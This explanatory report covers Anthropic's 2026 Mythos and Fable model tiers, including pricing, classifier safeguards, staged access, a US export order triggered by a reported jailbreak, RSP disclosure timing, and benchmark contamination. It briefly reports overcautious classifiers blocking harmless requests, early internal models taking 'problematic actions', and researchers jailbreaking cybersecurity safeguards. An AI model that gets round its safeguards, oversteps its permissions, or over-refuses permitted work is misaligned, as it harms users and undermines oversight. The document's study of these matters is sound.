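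Output also costs more than input, because a model can read a whole request at once but has to generate its answer one token at a time. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), a price list from 31 August, puts output at five times the price of input for every model. A million input tokens cost $1 for Haiku 4.5, $3 for Sonnet 4.6 and $5 for Opus 4.6.

A tier's price is weak evidence of how large its models are, because the developer decides what to charge. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two-thirds* describes a cut to $5 for input and $25 for output, which implies that the previous Opus cost $15 and $75. Anthropic called Opus 4.5 the best model in the world for programming, so it was not discounting a model it considered inferior.

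### From Capybara to Mythos and Fable

In one draft, the new tier was named "Capybara", and apparently so was the first model in it. According to The Decoder, Anthropic wrote in both drafts that it had chosen the name to evoke "the deep connective tissue that links together knowledge and ideas". That description fits "Mythos" better, so somebody probably wrote it for "Mythos" and kept it when trying out "Capybara". "Mythos" also fits better with the older names, since a haiku and a sonnet are poems and an opus is a work, usually of music.

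Anthropic announced the model on 7 April as Claude Mythos Preview and did not use the name Capybara. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains the name Mythos differently from the drafts, tracing it to the Ancient Greek for "utterance" or "narrative" and defining it as "the system of stories through which civilizations made sense of the world". Anthropic also began to refer to "Mythos-class" models there, so Mythos, like Capybara in the draft, became the name of both a model and a tier.

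Two months later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) defined Mythos-class models as a tier above Opus "in capability". The drafts had called the model "larger", but the definition does not mention size, so Anthropic could put a smaller model in the tier if it were capable enough.

The two models Anthropic launched on 9 June were the first with the new numbering. The 5 stands for the fifth generation of Claude models, so there was never a Mythos 1, 2, 3 or 4. "Fable" comes from the Latin *fabula*, "that which is told", which Anthropic relates to the Greek *mythos*. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed on 1 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The 5.2 models are the current versions as of December 2026.

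### One model with two sets of safeguards

A Fable and a Mythos with the same number are the same underlying model. Anthropic gave them different names because they have different safeguards. Fable is for the general public, and Mythos is for organisations that Anthropic has vetted.

Fable's main safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that check for misuse. If a classifier flags a request, Fable does not answer it. In Anthropic's apps, a weaker Opus model usually answers instead, but API customers have to set up this fallback themselves. At launch, Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using Claude's answers to train a competing model).

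Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers cautious. Fable 5 initially passed most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, so a student who asked how an enzyme works might have received an answer from the older model. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and that in the others Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. A biologist's requests would have triggered the classifiers far more often than an accountant's. In *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026), Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, conceded that the company might block some harmless requests at first. Anthropic later loosened the biology safeguards.

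Anthropic removes some safeguards for Mythos users, but not all. Security organisations got Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic also planned a version for biologists that would drop the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones. The June announcement calls this version Fable 5 in one paragraph and Mythos 5 in another.

Opus models have classifiers too, but less restrictive ones. Anthropic expected the cybersecurity classifiers on Opus 5 to intervene about 85% less often than those on Fable 5, according to *Introducing Claude Opus 5*. For example, Opus 5 could search source code for flaws, though its classifiers blocked it from writing exploits. A programmer checking code for security problems might therefore have found the cheaper tier more useful.

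Anthropic also required 30-day retention of everything business customers sent to Mythos-class models, so that it could investigate misuse. It had no such requirement for general use of Opus 5. For a law firm or a hospital, this difference in privacy could matter more than the price. By November, Anthropic was preparing an alternative that would keep the stored data on the customer's own systems.

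### What a job costs

Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.6. Project Glasswing members did not have to pay this at first, because Anthropic had promised them and other participants up to $100 million in usage credits.

Suppose a company asks a model to review a large program, and the model reads 2 million tokens and writes a 200,000-token report with suggested repairs. With Mythos Preview, the input costs 2 × $25 = $50 and the output costs 0.2 × $125 = $25, for a total of $75. The same job costs $10 + $5 = $15 with Opus 4.6 and $16 + $8 = $24 with Fable 5.2.

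| Release in 2026 | Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Cost of the example job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Opus 4.6 | $5 / $25 | $15 |
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | $25 / $125 | $75 |
| 9 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | $10 / $50 | $30 |
| 24 July | Opus 5 | $5 / $25 | $15 |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | $10 / $50 | $30 |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $12 |
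| 9 November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $24 |

At the list price, $100 million in credits would pay for about 1.3 million such jobs. The credits presumably cost Anthropic less than $100 million, but the company has not disclosed what it spends on running the model.

The April price fits the draft's warning that Mythos was very expensive to run, but it is hard to infer the cost from the price. Mythos Preview had few users, most of them on credits, so Anthropic did not need a price that would attract the public. Two months later it charged 60% less for Mythos 5, which it described as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases.

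Anthropic may have made the model more efficient, as it had planned in the draft. It could also have trained a smaller model that was just as good, or accepted a lower profit. The company has not said which. Mythos Preview's price of $25, compared with $5 for Opus 4.6, therefore does not show that it was five times as large.

Competition probably explains some of the later cuts. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* presents Opus 5 as a response to price pressure from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and from Chinese companies. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, placed the November cut amid an industry price war as Anthropic prepared to go public. The new price was 20% below OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra's.

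### Why the price per token can mislead

Many customers pay less than the prices in the table. Anthropic halves the price of jobs that can wait for batch processing, and it charges much less for text that the model has recently processed. The second discount matters for programming agents, which repeatedly send the same code to the model.

Suppose the 2 million input tokens in the example are 200,000 tokens of code that the model reads ten times. With Fable 5, storing the code on the first reading costs $2.50, the nine repeat readings cost $1.80 and the output costs $10, so the bill is $14.30 instead of $30. Fable 5.1 had the same basic price, but Anthropic cut the charge for repeat readings from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens, which would lower the bill to $12.95. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that the release would lower costs for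 some users, partly because of this change.

Models also differ in how many tokens they need for the same job. Customers can choose an "effort" setting, and at higher effort a model generally uses more tokens to think and check its work. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) compares costs that Anthropic reported for a set of difficult programming tasks. Fable 5.2 at "High" effort averaged $6.72 per task, while Opus 5.5 at its highest setting averaged $12.82 for a nearly identical score. Opus 5.5's standard price per token was half that of Fable 5.2, so it must have used far more tokens.

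This comparison favors Fable because it pairs Fable's moderate setting with the other model's most expensive one. Fable's highest setting cost $44.70 per task and scored worse than the setting below it. A company choosing between the tiers would do better to test both on a sample of its own work than to compare price lists.

### Did the tier stay above Opus?

Mythos-class models have always cost at least twice as much per token as the newest Opus. Their lead in ability has been less secure.

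In June, Fable 5 clearly ranked above Opus. Anthropic called it more capable than any model it had previously released to the public, and the weaker Opus 4.8 answered requests that Fable's classifiers blocked. On 24 July Anthropic released Opus 5, which it said came close to Fable 5 at half the price. Opus 5 led on several tests of coding and office work but trailed Mythos 5 in hacking and biology. In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic judged the model "not more capable overall" than Fable 5.

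*Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, found Fable 5 still worth its higher price for some uses because Opus 5 was worse at recalling facts and more likely to make things up. Larger models tend to remember more facts, so this would fit with Fable 5 being the larger of the two, though training could also explain it.

Opus 5.5 disrupted the ranking of the tiers on 22 September, three weeks after the release of Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) puts the new model level with Fable 5.1 "on most work". A Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), reported that the company called Opus 5.5 its most powerful model to date.

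Fable 5.1 looks even worse in the figures Anthropic published later. The company's *Claude Fable 5.2* page compares its recent models on 15 measures. Opus 5.5 beats the 5.1 version of Fable or Mythos on 14 of them, including both cybersecurity tests, and loses the other by 0.3 percentage points. Anthropic chose these tests to advertise Fable 5.2, so they may exaggerate its predecessor's weaknesses. Even so, it is hard to argue that Fable 5.1 was above Opus 5.5 in anything but price, which was two and a half times as high per token.

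This lasted seven weeks, until Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, which beat Opus 5.5 on 14 of the same 15 measures. "Above Opus" was true when Anthropic wrote the drafts, false for part of the autumn, and true again in December 2026. The description is most reliable for models released at about the same time, because a new Opus can overtake an older Mythos-class model.

Mythos Preview has probably fallen well behind newer models. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as at least comparable to it in most cases and Fable 5.1 as an improvement on Fable 5. Opus 5.5 then matched or beat Fable 5.1. If those comparisons hold for the code review in the example, then less than six months after the April announcement, a customer could get work at least as good as Mythos Preview's for $12 instead of $75. Anthropic now advises customers to start with Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding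 and office work, even though Fable 5.2 is more capable.

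## From early access to wider release

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic let hardly anyone use Mythos Preview. It gave the model first to its own staff, then to a small group of customers, then to about 50 organisations, and by early June to about 200. On 9 June Anthropic released a version with strong safeguards to the public. Three days later, the company switched it off in response to an order from the US government.

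### Inside Anthropic

Early training results suggested that Mythos would be unusually capable, and Anthropic worried about what it might do to the company's own systems. A model working as an agent can run commands, so it can delete files or loosen security settings while trying to finish a task. Anthropic therefore spent 24 hours on an alignment review, a check of whether the model behaves as intended, before giving staff an early version on 24 February.

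Although the model passed, Anthropic reported in its system card that it had found problems in its own safety processes after staff began using the model. It also described "problematic actions" by early internal versions. Anthropic rated Mythos Preview its best-behaved model by almost every measure, but said its rare misbehavior could be "very concerning" because a model this good at hacking can do more damage.

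### The first customers and Project Glasswing

Outside customers got access next. On 7 April Anthropic wrote that many of its partners had been using the model for several weeks, so they probably started around mid-March, before the leak.

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing that day with twelve launch partners, including itself. The other eleven were the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA; the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not list them.

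All of them could use the model only for cybersecurity. They could search their own code and open-source code for flaws, test finished programs without seeing the source code, and run penetration tests, which are authorised attacks meant to find weaknesses. For example, JPMorganChase could use Mythos Preview to scan its payment software but not to analyse shares.

Besides up to $100 million in usage credits, Anthropic gave $4 million in cash to open-source security, with $2.5 million going through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Partners were to share what they learned with one another as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

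### Why Anthropic held the model back

Anthropic said it held back a general release mainly because of the risk of hacking. In its tests, Mythos Preview had found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and the company feared that attackers would use a generally available version to do the same. It said it would need safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and planned to try them first on a less risky Opus model. Cost may also have contributed, since the drafts had described the model as very expensive to run.

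Anthropic said that its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) was not the reason it limited access. It reviewed the dangers the policy covers and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. It thought the risk from new chemical and biological weapons would stay low, "with substantial uncertainty", even if anyone could use the model.

Anthropic thus held the model back when its published rules did not require it to, which is to its credit. But this meant the rules also set no conditions for releasing it, so the company alone would decide when its safeguards were good enough.

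### Did Anthropic publish its risk discussion late?

The RSP required Anthropic to publish some information about Mythos, and the forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the risk discussion was late.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February, the day staff got the model. Under it, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. GovAI says these reports explain why Anthropic is going ahead with its models and let it signal when it thinks the industry as a whole is taking unacceptable risks. If Anthropic "publicly deploys" a model between reports that is significantly more capable than those it has already covered, it must publish a "discussion" of how the model affects its assessment of risk. It published this discussion for Mythos Preview on 7 April.

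The launch partners had the model weeks earlier. If giving it to them was a public deployment, the discussion was due then. The policy does not define "public deployment", so the post examined how Anthropic had used the term. In the system card, Anthropic cites the public-deployment rule to explain what it is publishing, which implies that Glasswing triggered the rule. If access for about 50 organisations counts as public, it is hard to see why access for only the largest of them would not. The post adds that these partners run so much of the internet that a misbehaving model could do about as much harm there as anywhere.

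A commenter replied that a model is public when a member of the public can use it, which nobody could in April. This is the ordinary meaning of the word and Anthropic's best defence. The commenter also suggested, less convincingly, that the awkward passage in the system card might have been copied from an earlier card or written when Anthropic still planned a general release. The card was the first written under version 3 of the policy, so there was no earlier card under the same rule to copy from, and Logan Graham of the Frontier Red Team has said the company never formally planned to make this version generally available.

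Anthropic's wording also helps its critics. The system card describes the decision to "release the model to a small number of partners", then immediately paraphrases the rule as applying "if we release a model". By that paraphrase, the launch partners' early access looks like a release too.

The post makes a second, weaker complaint about internal use. Anthropic must also publish a discussion within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significant risks beyond those of its public models. If it had determined this on 24 February, the discussion would have been due on about 25 March. But the policy sets no deadline for making the determination, and Anthropic may never have made one. It judged the risk of Mythos Preview acting against its developers' intentions to be "very low, but higher than for previous models", and nobody outside the company can say whether that counts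 as "significant".

No reply from Anthropic appears under the post. The company probably broke the public-deployment rule as it seems to have understood it, though not as most people would read it. The delay was only a few weeks, but it mattered because a discussion published in mid-March would have made Mythos public before Fortune did. The post's author thought the details mattered little in themselves, and worried more that a company unable to follow its own checklist would do worse with harder decisions.

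### From 50 organisations to the public

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. They included power, water, healthcare and communications companies, and many were suppliers whose code other organisations depend on. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model.

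Anthropic declined to name the 150 additional groups, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) noted a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had also received access.

In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need "highly robust safeguards", and that no developer, itself included, had yet built them as far as it knew. One week later, it released Fable 5 to the public and said its safeguards were now robust enough.

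A week was little time to solve a problem that the whole industry had failed to solve. Anthropic had more likely lowered one of its aims, though it may instead have written the first statement some time before publishing it. On 2 June it wanted safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough not to hinder defenders. Fable 5's safeguards were strong but, by Anthropic's own account, imprecise, so they passed many harmless requests to a weaker model.

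There was some evidence that the safeguards were strong. Anthropic had invited outsiders to look for jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and paid for successful ones. In more than 1,000 hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that works for a wide range of dangerous requests, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short first round of testing. Anthropic said that preventing jailbreaks completely was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to catch in time.

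Organisations that already had Mythos Preview could move to Mythos 5, and everyone else got Fable 5. Subscribers could use Fable 5 at no extra cost until 22 June. After that, Anthropic planned to charge them for usage until it had more computing capacity.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had gone from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version. Dianne Penn, the Anthropic product manager, told Nolan that this was because the company had become more confident in the safeguards. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to release its best model, since it had confidentially filed to go public just over a week earlier.

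### The export order of 12 June

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly warned senior US officials that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to provide information about cyberattacks that its safeguards should have withheld. *A warning from Amazon reportedly led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) uses several news reports to reconstruct what followed. Amazon was a Glasswing launch partner, and it is unclear whether it had tested the model on its own initiative or because the White House asked. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls with officials that the bypass was narrow.

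He did not persuade them. At 5.21pm Washington time on Friday, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. US export controls treat giving a technology to a non-citizen as an export, even inside the United States, so the order covered some of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to do so.

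The United States had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model that the public was already using. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the national security concern. The company said it had seen only minor findings, which other public models could match. It argued that AI companies could hardly release anything if the government treated every narrow jailbreak this way. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

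David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that administration officials hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and Fable would return "as soon as possible", according to InfoQ (2026). An unnamed official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same risk because none had reached Mythos's level, and that any future model that reached it would have to go through the government before release. Semafor reported a concern that a group linked to China might already have used the bypass, but it could not establish what evidence officials had.

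The order had critics outside Anthropic. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked in the same administration, could not tell whether it was an attack on one company or extreme caution about national security, and called it "simply cartoonish". Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, feared that AI companies would become less open with the government about their models. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration among customers across the cybersecurity and technology industries.

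By 15 June a group of security experts had called on the government in an open letter to lift the controls. One of them was Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security and a former government adviser. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that she agreed with Amazon that the bypass was easy, but thought that defenders needed the ability it exposed more than attackers did, and that trying to remove it would only make the model worse at defence. Moussouris had read Amazon's report because Anthropic asked her to review it, so her opinion was informed but not entirely detached.

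The order was also broader than its reported cause, a jailbreak of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Mythos 5 had no such safeguards, so the jailbreak gave its users nothing new, but the order still took the model away from the power companies and software makers that Anthropic had vetted. Covering both versions makes more sense if the government was worried about foreigners using the underlying model at all, but in that case the jailbreak was hardly the main issue.

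### How the interruption ended

The government eased its restrictions in two steps. In a letter dated 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" and could give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Fortune's *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026) noted that the letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the partners were more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day absence.

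Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of the settlement. Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. It promised to give the government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks to the government quickly and to contribute staff and computing power to joint research.

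Anthropic also repeated Amazon's test on other models, and several less capable ones found the same flaws as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including Haiku 4.5, the smallest it sold. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Most of the public evidence on this point comes from Anthropic, which had a great deal to lose, but Amazon or the government could easily contradict the claim if it were false.

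The dispute was harder to settle because there was no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, using four measures: how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must still do, and how easily others could find it. According to Anthropic, Amazon's discovery would score low on the first measure.

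While the controls were in force, OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request and postponed a wider release. Bove described the relationship between Anthropic and the White House afterwards as an uneasy truce. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and Amodei had reportedly turned down requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. But Anthropic was about to sell shares and could not easily accept the risk of the government making its best product unavailable again.

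### Vetted access after the summer

After returning Fable 5 to the public, Anthropic widened access to the less restricted Mythos models. On 21 August, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that large business customers could run Mythos 5 through Anthropic's Claude Security product. The customer chooses a program to scan, and Mythos 5 returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. A person must approve each repair. Anthropic was also working with security companies to build the model into their products in the same way.

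This arrangement gives customers the model's results without letting them prompt it directly. Because they can only press "scan", they have much less room to misuse Mythos 5 than someone who can type anything to it and might steer it towards writing an exploit. Axios reported that Mythos 5.1, which followed on 1 September, remained limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences.

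On 6 October Anthropic replaced case-by-case invitations with an application process. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers, all of which include Mythos models.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
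| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

An independent researcher with a paid subscription and a passport can now apply to use a Mythos model for defensive work. Six months earlier, Anthropic had limited the first Mythos model to about 50 organisations. The higher tiers have stricter requirements. A company applying for Red Team Access must carry out background checks and provide evidence such as professional certifications or a past test report. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each new application for Specialized Access, but Project Glasswing members move into that tier without a new approval for current models.

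Anthropic still forbids some uses in every tier, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. It also generally keeps records of what participants do, and can narrow or withdraw their access at its sole discretion.

### Time for defenders, or control over who is defended?

Anthropic still justified restricted release as it had in its drafts, by arguing that defenders needed a head start. In June the company expected many competitors to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. The head start also helps organizations that aren't partners. If Microsoft uses Mythos to find a flaw in Windows, a hospital outside Project Glasswing gets the patch. But the head start doesn't help secure a booking system that the hospital's own staff wrote unless the hospital can use the model too.

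According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), the drawback is that a security company's success, which used to depend on talent, data and infrastructure, now also depends on access to models, and two AI companies control that access. Organisations spent the two months after the April announcement lobbying Anthropic for access. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were in the first group, and any competitor left out had to explain to customers why it lacked the tool Anthropic was calling the best in the world. OpenAI was also vetting security professionals for a less restricted version of its GPT-5.5. Axios also observed that selective access lets the AI companies look responsible while still making money from their most dangerous models.

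Anthropic's published criteria show how much discretion it has. Anthropic considers the laws of the country where an applicant operates and whether someone could force the applicant to hand over access. It is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These precautions are sensible, but they require judgements about foreign governments and national defence, which voters might expect elected officials to make.

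The complaint about control is mostly about who chooses a model's users, which is a separate question from whether to restrict the model. Anthropic acknowledged this in April, when it suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually run such work. In June it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, about a thousand times as many as it was then serving. A government would not necessarily choose better. The June order cut off both defenders and possible attackers with little explanation, and the first to get Mythos 5 back were American.

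The strongest argument for Anthropic's approach is that it was temporary. A restriction that lasts six months while defenders repair their software is easier to justify than a permanent one, and by October the company had opened applications to individuals. The argument is weaker for organisations that Anthropic still turns away, because they face the same attackers as everyone else.

On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their strongest internal models could ever be released safely, and that staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. Anthropic answered that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. An internal-only model would give outside defenders no head start, while the company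 that built it kept the full benefit. The public might not know the model existed, because under the version of the RSP that applied when Anthropic's staff first got Mythos, Anthropic must publish a risk discussion for a model that never leaves the company only if Anthropic itself decides that the risks are significant.

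## How large the jump in general ability was

Most of the early evidence about Mythos Preview's general ability came from Anthropic. The spokesperson's phrase "a step change" would be accurate only if the model improved more than the earlier trend predicted, and on many kinds of task.

A gain above the trend can come from a one-time jump or a faster rate of progress, and it takes several more models to tell which. Suppose the models of two companies have both been improving by 1 point a month on some index. Company A then makes a single extra jump of 5 points and continues at its old pace, while company B makes no jump but starts improving by 2 points a month. After five months, both have gained 10 points. After a year, A has gained 17 points and B has gained 24.

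### The scores against Opus 4.6

In the April system card, Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 and with OpenAI's and Google's best public models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Test | What the model must do | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Better of the two rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair faults in real open-source programs | 93.9% | 80.8% | 80.6% (Gemini; no GPT-5.4 score) |
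| SWE-bench Pro | Make harder repairs that involve several files | 77.8% | 53.4% | 57.7% (GPT-5.4) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Complete varied tasks by typing commands to a computer | 82.0% | 65.4% | 75.1% (GPT-5.4) |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level multiple-choice science questions | 94.5% | 91.3% | 94.3% (Gemini) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | Answer expert questions from many academic subjects | 56.8% | 40.0% | 44.4% (Gemini) |
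| USAMO 2026 | Write proofs for an American school mathematics olympiad | 97.6% | 42.3% | 95.2% (GPT-5.4) |
| OSWorld | Operate ordinary desktop software | 79.6% | 72.7% | 75.0% (GPT-5.4) |

Mythos Preview beat Opus 4.6 on all of them, and on some by a wide margin. On SWE-bench Pro, Mythos Preview repaired roughly 570 of the 731 faults and Opus 4.6 roughly 390. The Terminal-Bench figures are harder to compare because OpenAI ran GPT-5.4 with its own specialised software. When Anthropic ran a corrected version of the test with much longer time limits, Mythos Preview scored 92.1% and GPT-5.4 75.3%.

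Opus 4.6 was unusually weak at proofs. Most of the 55-point gain on the olympiad, which looks like the largest in the table, brought Claude level with GPT-5.4, which had already scored 95.2%.

### Tests that are too easy

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the gap between Mythos's 94.5% and Opus 4.6's 91.3% is about six questions. The two models could differ more at science than these scores suggest, because Opus 4.6 had left only 8.7 points to gain, and some of those may depend on ambiguous or faulty questions.

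By then, the test could barely distinguish between such strong models. In June, Mythos 5 scored 94.1%, slightly below Mythos Preview, even though it was stronger overall. Anthropic called the test saturated and planned to stop reporting it.

A score near the ceiling can also hide a gain in efficiency. On BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure facts on the web, Mythos Preview scored only slightly higher than Opus 4.6 (86.9% against 83.7%) but used about a fifth as many tokens. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Claude Mythos #3* that each token cost five times as much, so customers would have paid about the same.

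The opposite mistake is to choose a test that makes steady progress look sudden. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Scott Alexander's example of an AI that starts with an IQ of 100 and gains a point a year. If the test consists only of tasks that require an IQ of 120, the AI scores zero for 20 years and then jumps to 100%. Mowshowitz accepts the point but adds that if those are the tasks people care about, the practical effect really is sudden.

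### Memorised answers and flawed questions

SWE-bench takes its problems from public software projects, so a model may have seen the official fixes during training. To check for this, Anthropic had a Claude model compare each attempted fix with the official one and estimate the probability that the tested model had memorised it. A second, simpler program looked for copied comments. If either check flagged any model's attempt at a problem, Anthropic removed that problem for every model and recalculated the scores.

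It repeated this at every level of strictness. At its reference setting, which removed 8 to 15% of the problems, Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points. That would still leave a lead of more than 20 points on SWE-bench Pro. Anthropic concluded that memorisation was not a primary explanation for the gains, but acknowledged that the pattern was consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder problems.

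The blog post *How good is Mythos?*, from May 2026, gives a strong reason to doubt this conclusion for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had examined 138 of that test's 500 problems and found serious defects in about 82 (59.4%). In one, a repair passes the hidden tests only if it contains a function named `get_annotation`. The problem description never mentions that name, so a model can only guess or remember it.

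If none of the 82 defective problems could be solved fairly, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, solving about 470 problems, including at least 52 of the defective ones. Lucky guesses might explain a few of those, but hardly 52. Some of the gain therefore probably came from memory, so the score is poor evidence of a step change.

SWE-bench Pro is better evidence, because its designers chose software whose licences make it less likely to appear in training data. But *How good is Mythos?* points out that Anthropic's own check gave the typical Pro problem a higher probability of memorisation (42%) than the typical Verified problem (35%). Either Pro had leaked into the training data too, or the check was unreliable. The post also reports that Anthropic's memorisation chart implies a Pro score of 84.8%, while its results table gives 77.8%.

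Other checks are more reassuring. The olympiad took place on 21 and 22 March 2026, after Anthropic had finished collecting Mythos Preview's training data, so the model could not have memorised the solutions. Two of the three AI judges were Claude models, which could have favoured it, but Anthropic used the lowest of the three marks. The Google judge found no fault in 58 of the 60 solutions. For CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts, Anthropic rewrote 100 questions so that the answers changed, for example by asking for the second-lowest line instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview did better on the new questions than on the originals. Anthropic left out one image test, MMMU-Pro, because many of its pictures were in the training data and Anthropic could not estimate the effect.

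### One score from many tests

Anthropic chose which results to publish, and any single test can mislead. A combined index reduces both problems. The Epoch Capabilities Index places models and tests on the same scale, using a statistical method that exam boards also use to compare students who took different exams. The method rates a test as hard if strong models fail it, and rates a model as strong if it passes hard tests. It estimates all these ratings together, so a model needs scores on only some of the tests. Epoch AI also converts an index value back into the expected score on each test for a model at that level.

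Anthropic built its own version, the AECI, from about 300 models and hundreds of tests. Most of the tests are internal, which makes them harder to memorise, but outsiders cannot check them. AECI values are not comparable with Epoch AI's.

To check whether the pace of improvement had changed, Anthropic plotted its record-setting models by date and index score. It fitted one straight line to the models before a chosen breakpoint model and another to those after it, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means that scores rose twice as fast after the breakpoint. Anthropic tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

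The range is wide because the later line is based on very few models. With the break at Opus 4.5, the yearly rise in scores goes from about 15 points to about 29, which gives the ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, the later line is based on two models that Anthropic announced two months apart. Its slope is about 67 points a year, which gives the ratio of 4.3, but two months of progress is a poor basis for estimating a yearly rate.

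Mythos Preview's score was also uncertain, because most of the tests were too easy to measure it precisely. In June, Anthropic put its highest-scoring version at 158.9, with a 95% range from 156.2 to 162.8. Scores ordinarily rise by about 15 points a year, so that range covers more than five months of progress.

When Anthropic repeated the analysis without certain groups of tests and models, it still found an upward bend, but its size varied a lot. The company was most worried about its selection of tests, since a different reasonable selection could have made Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. The April data are therefore good evidence that the model was above Anthropic's own trend, but only weak evidence of how far.

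### Did AI speed up the work?

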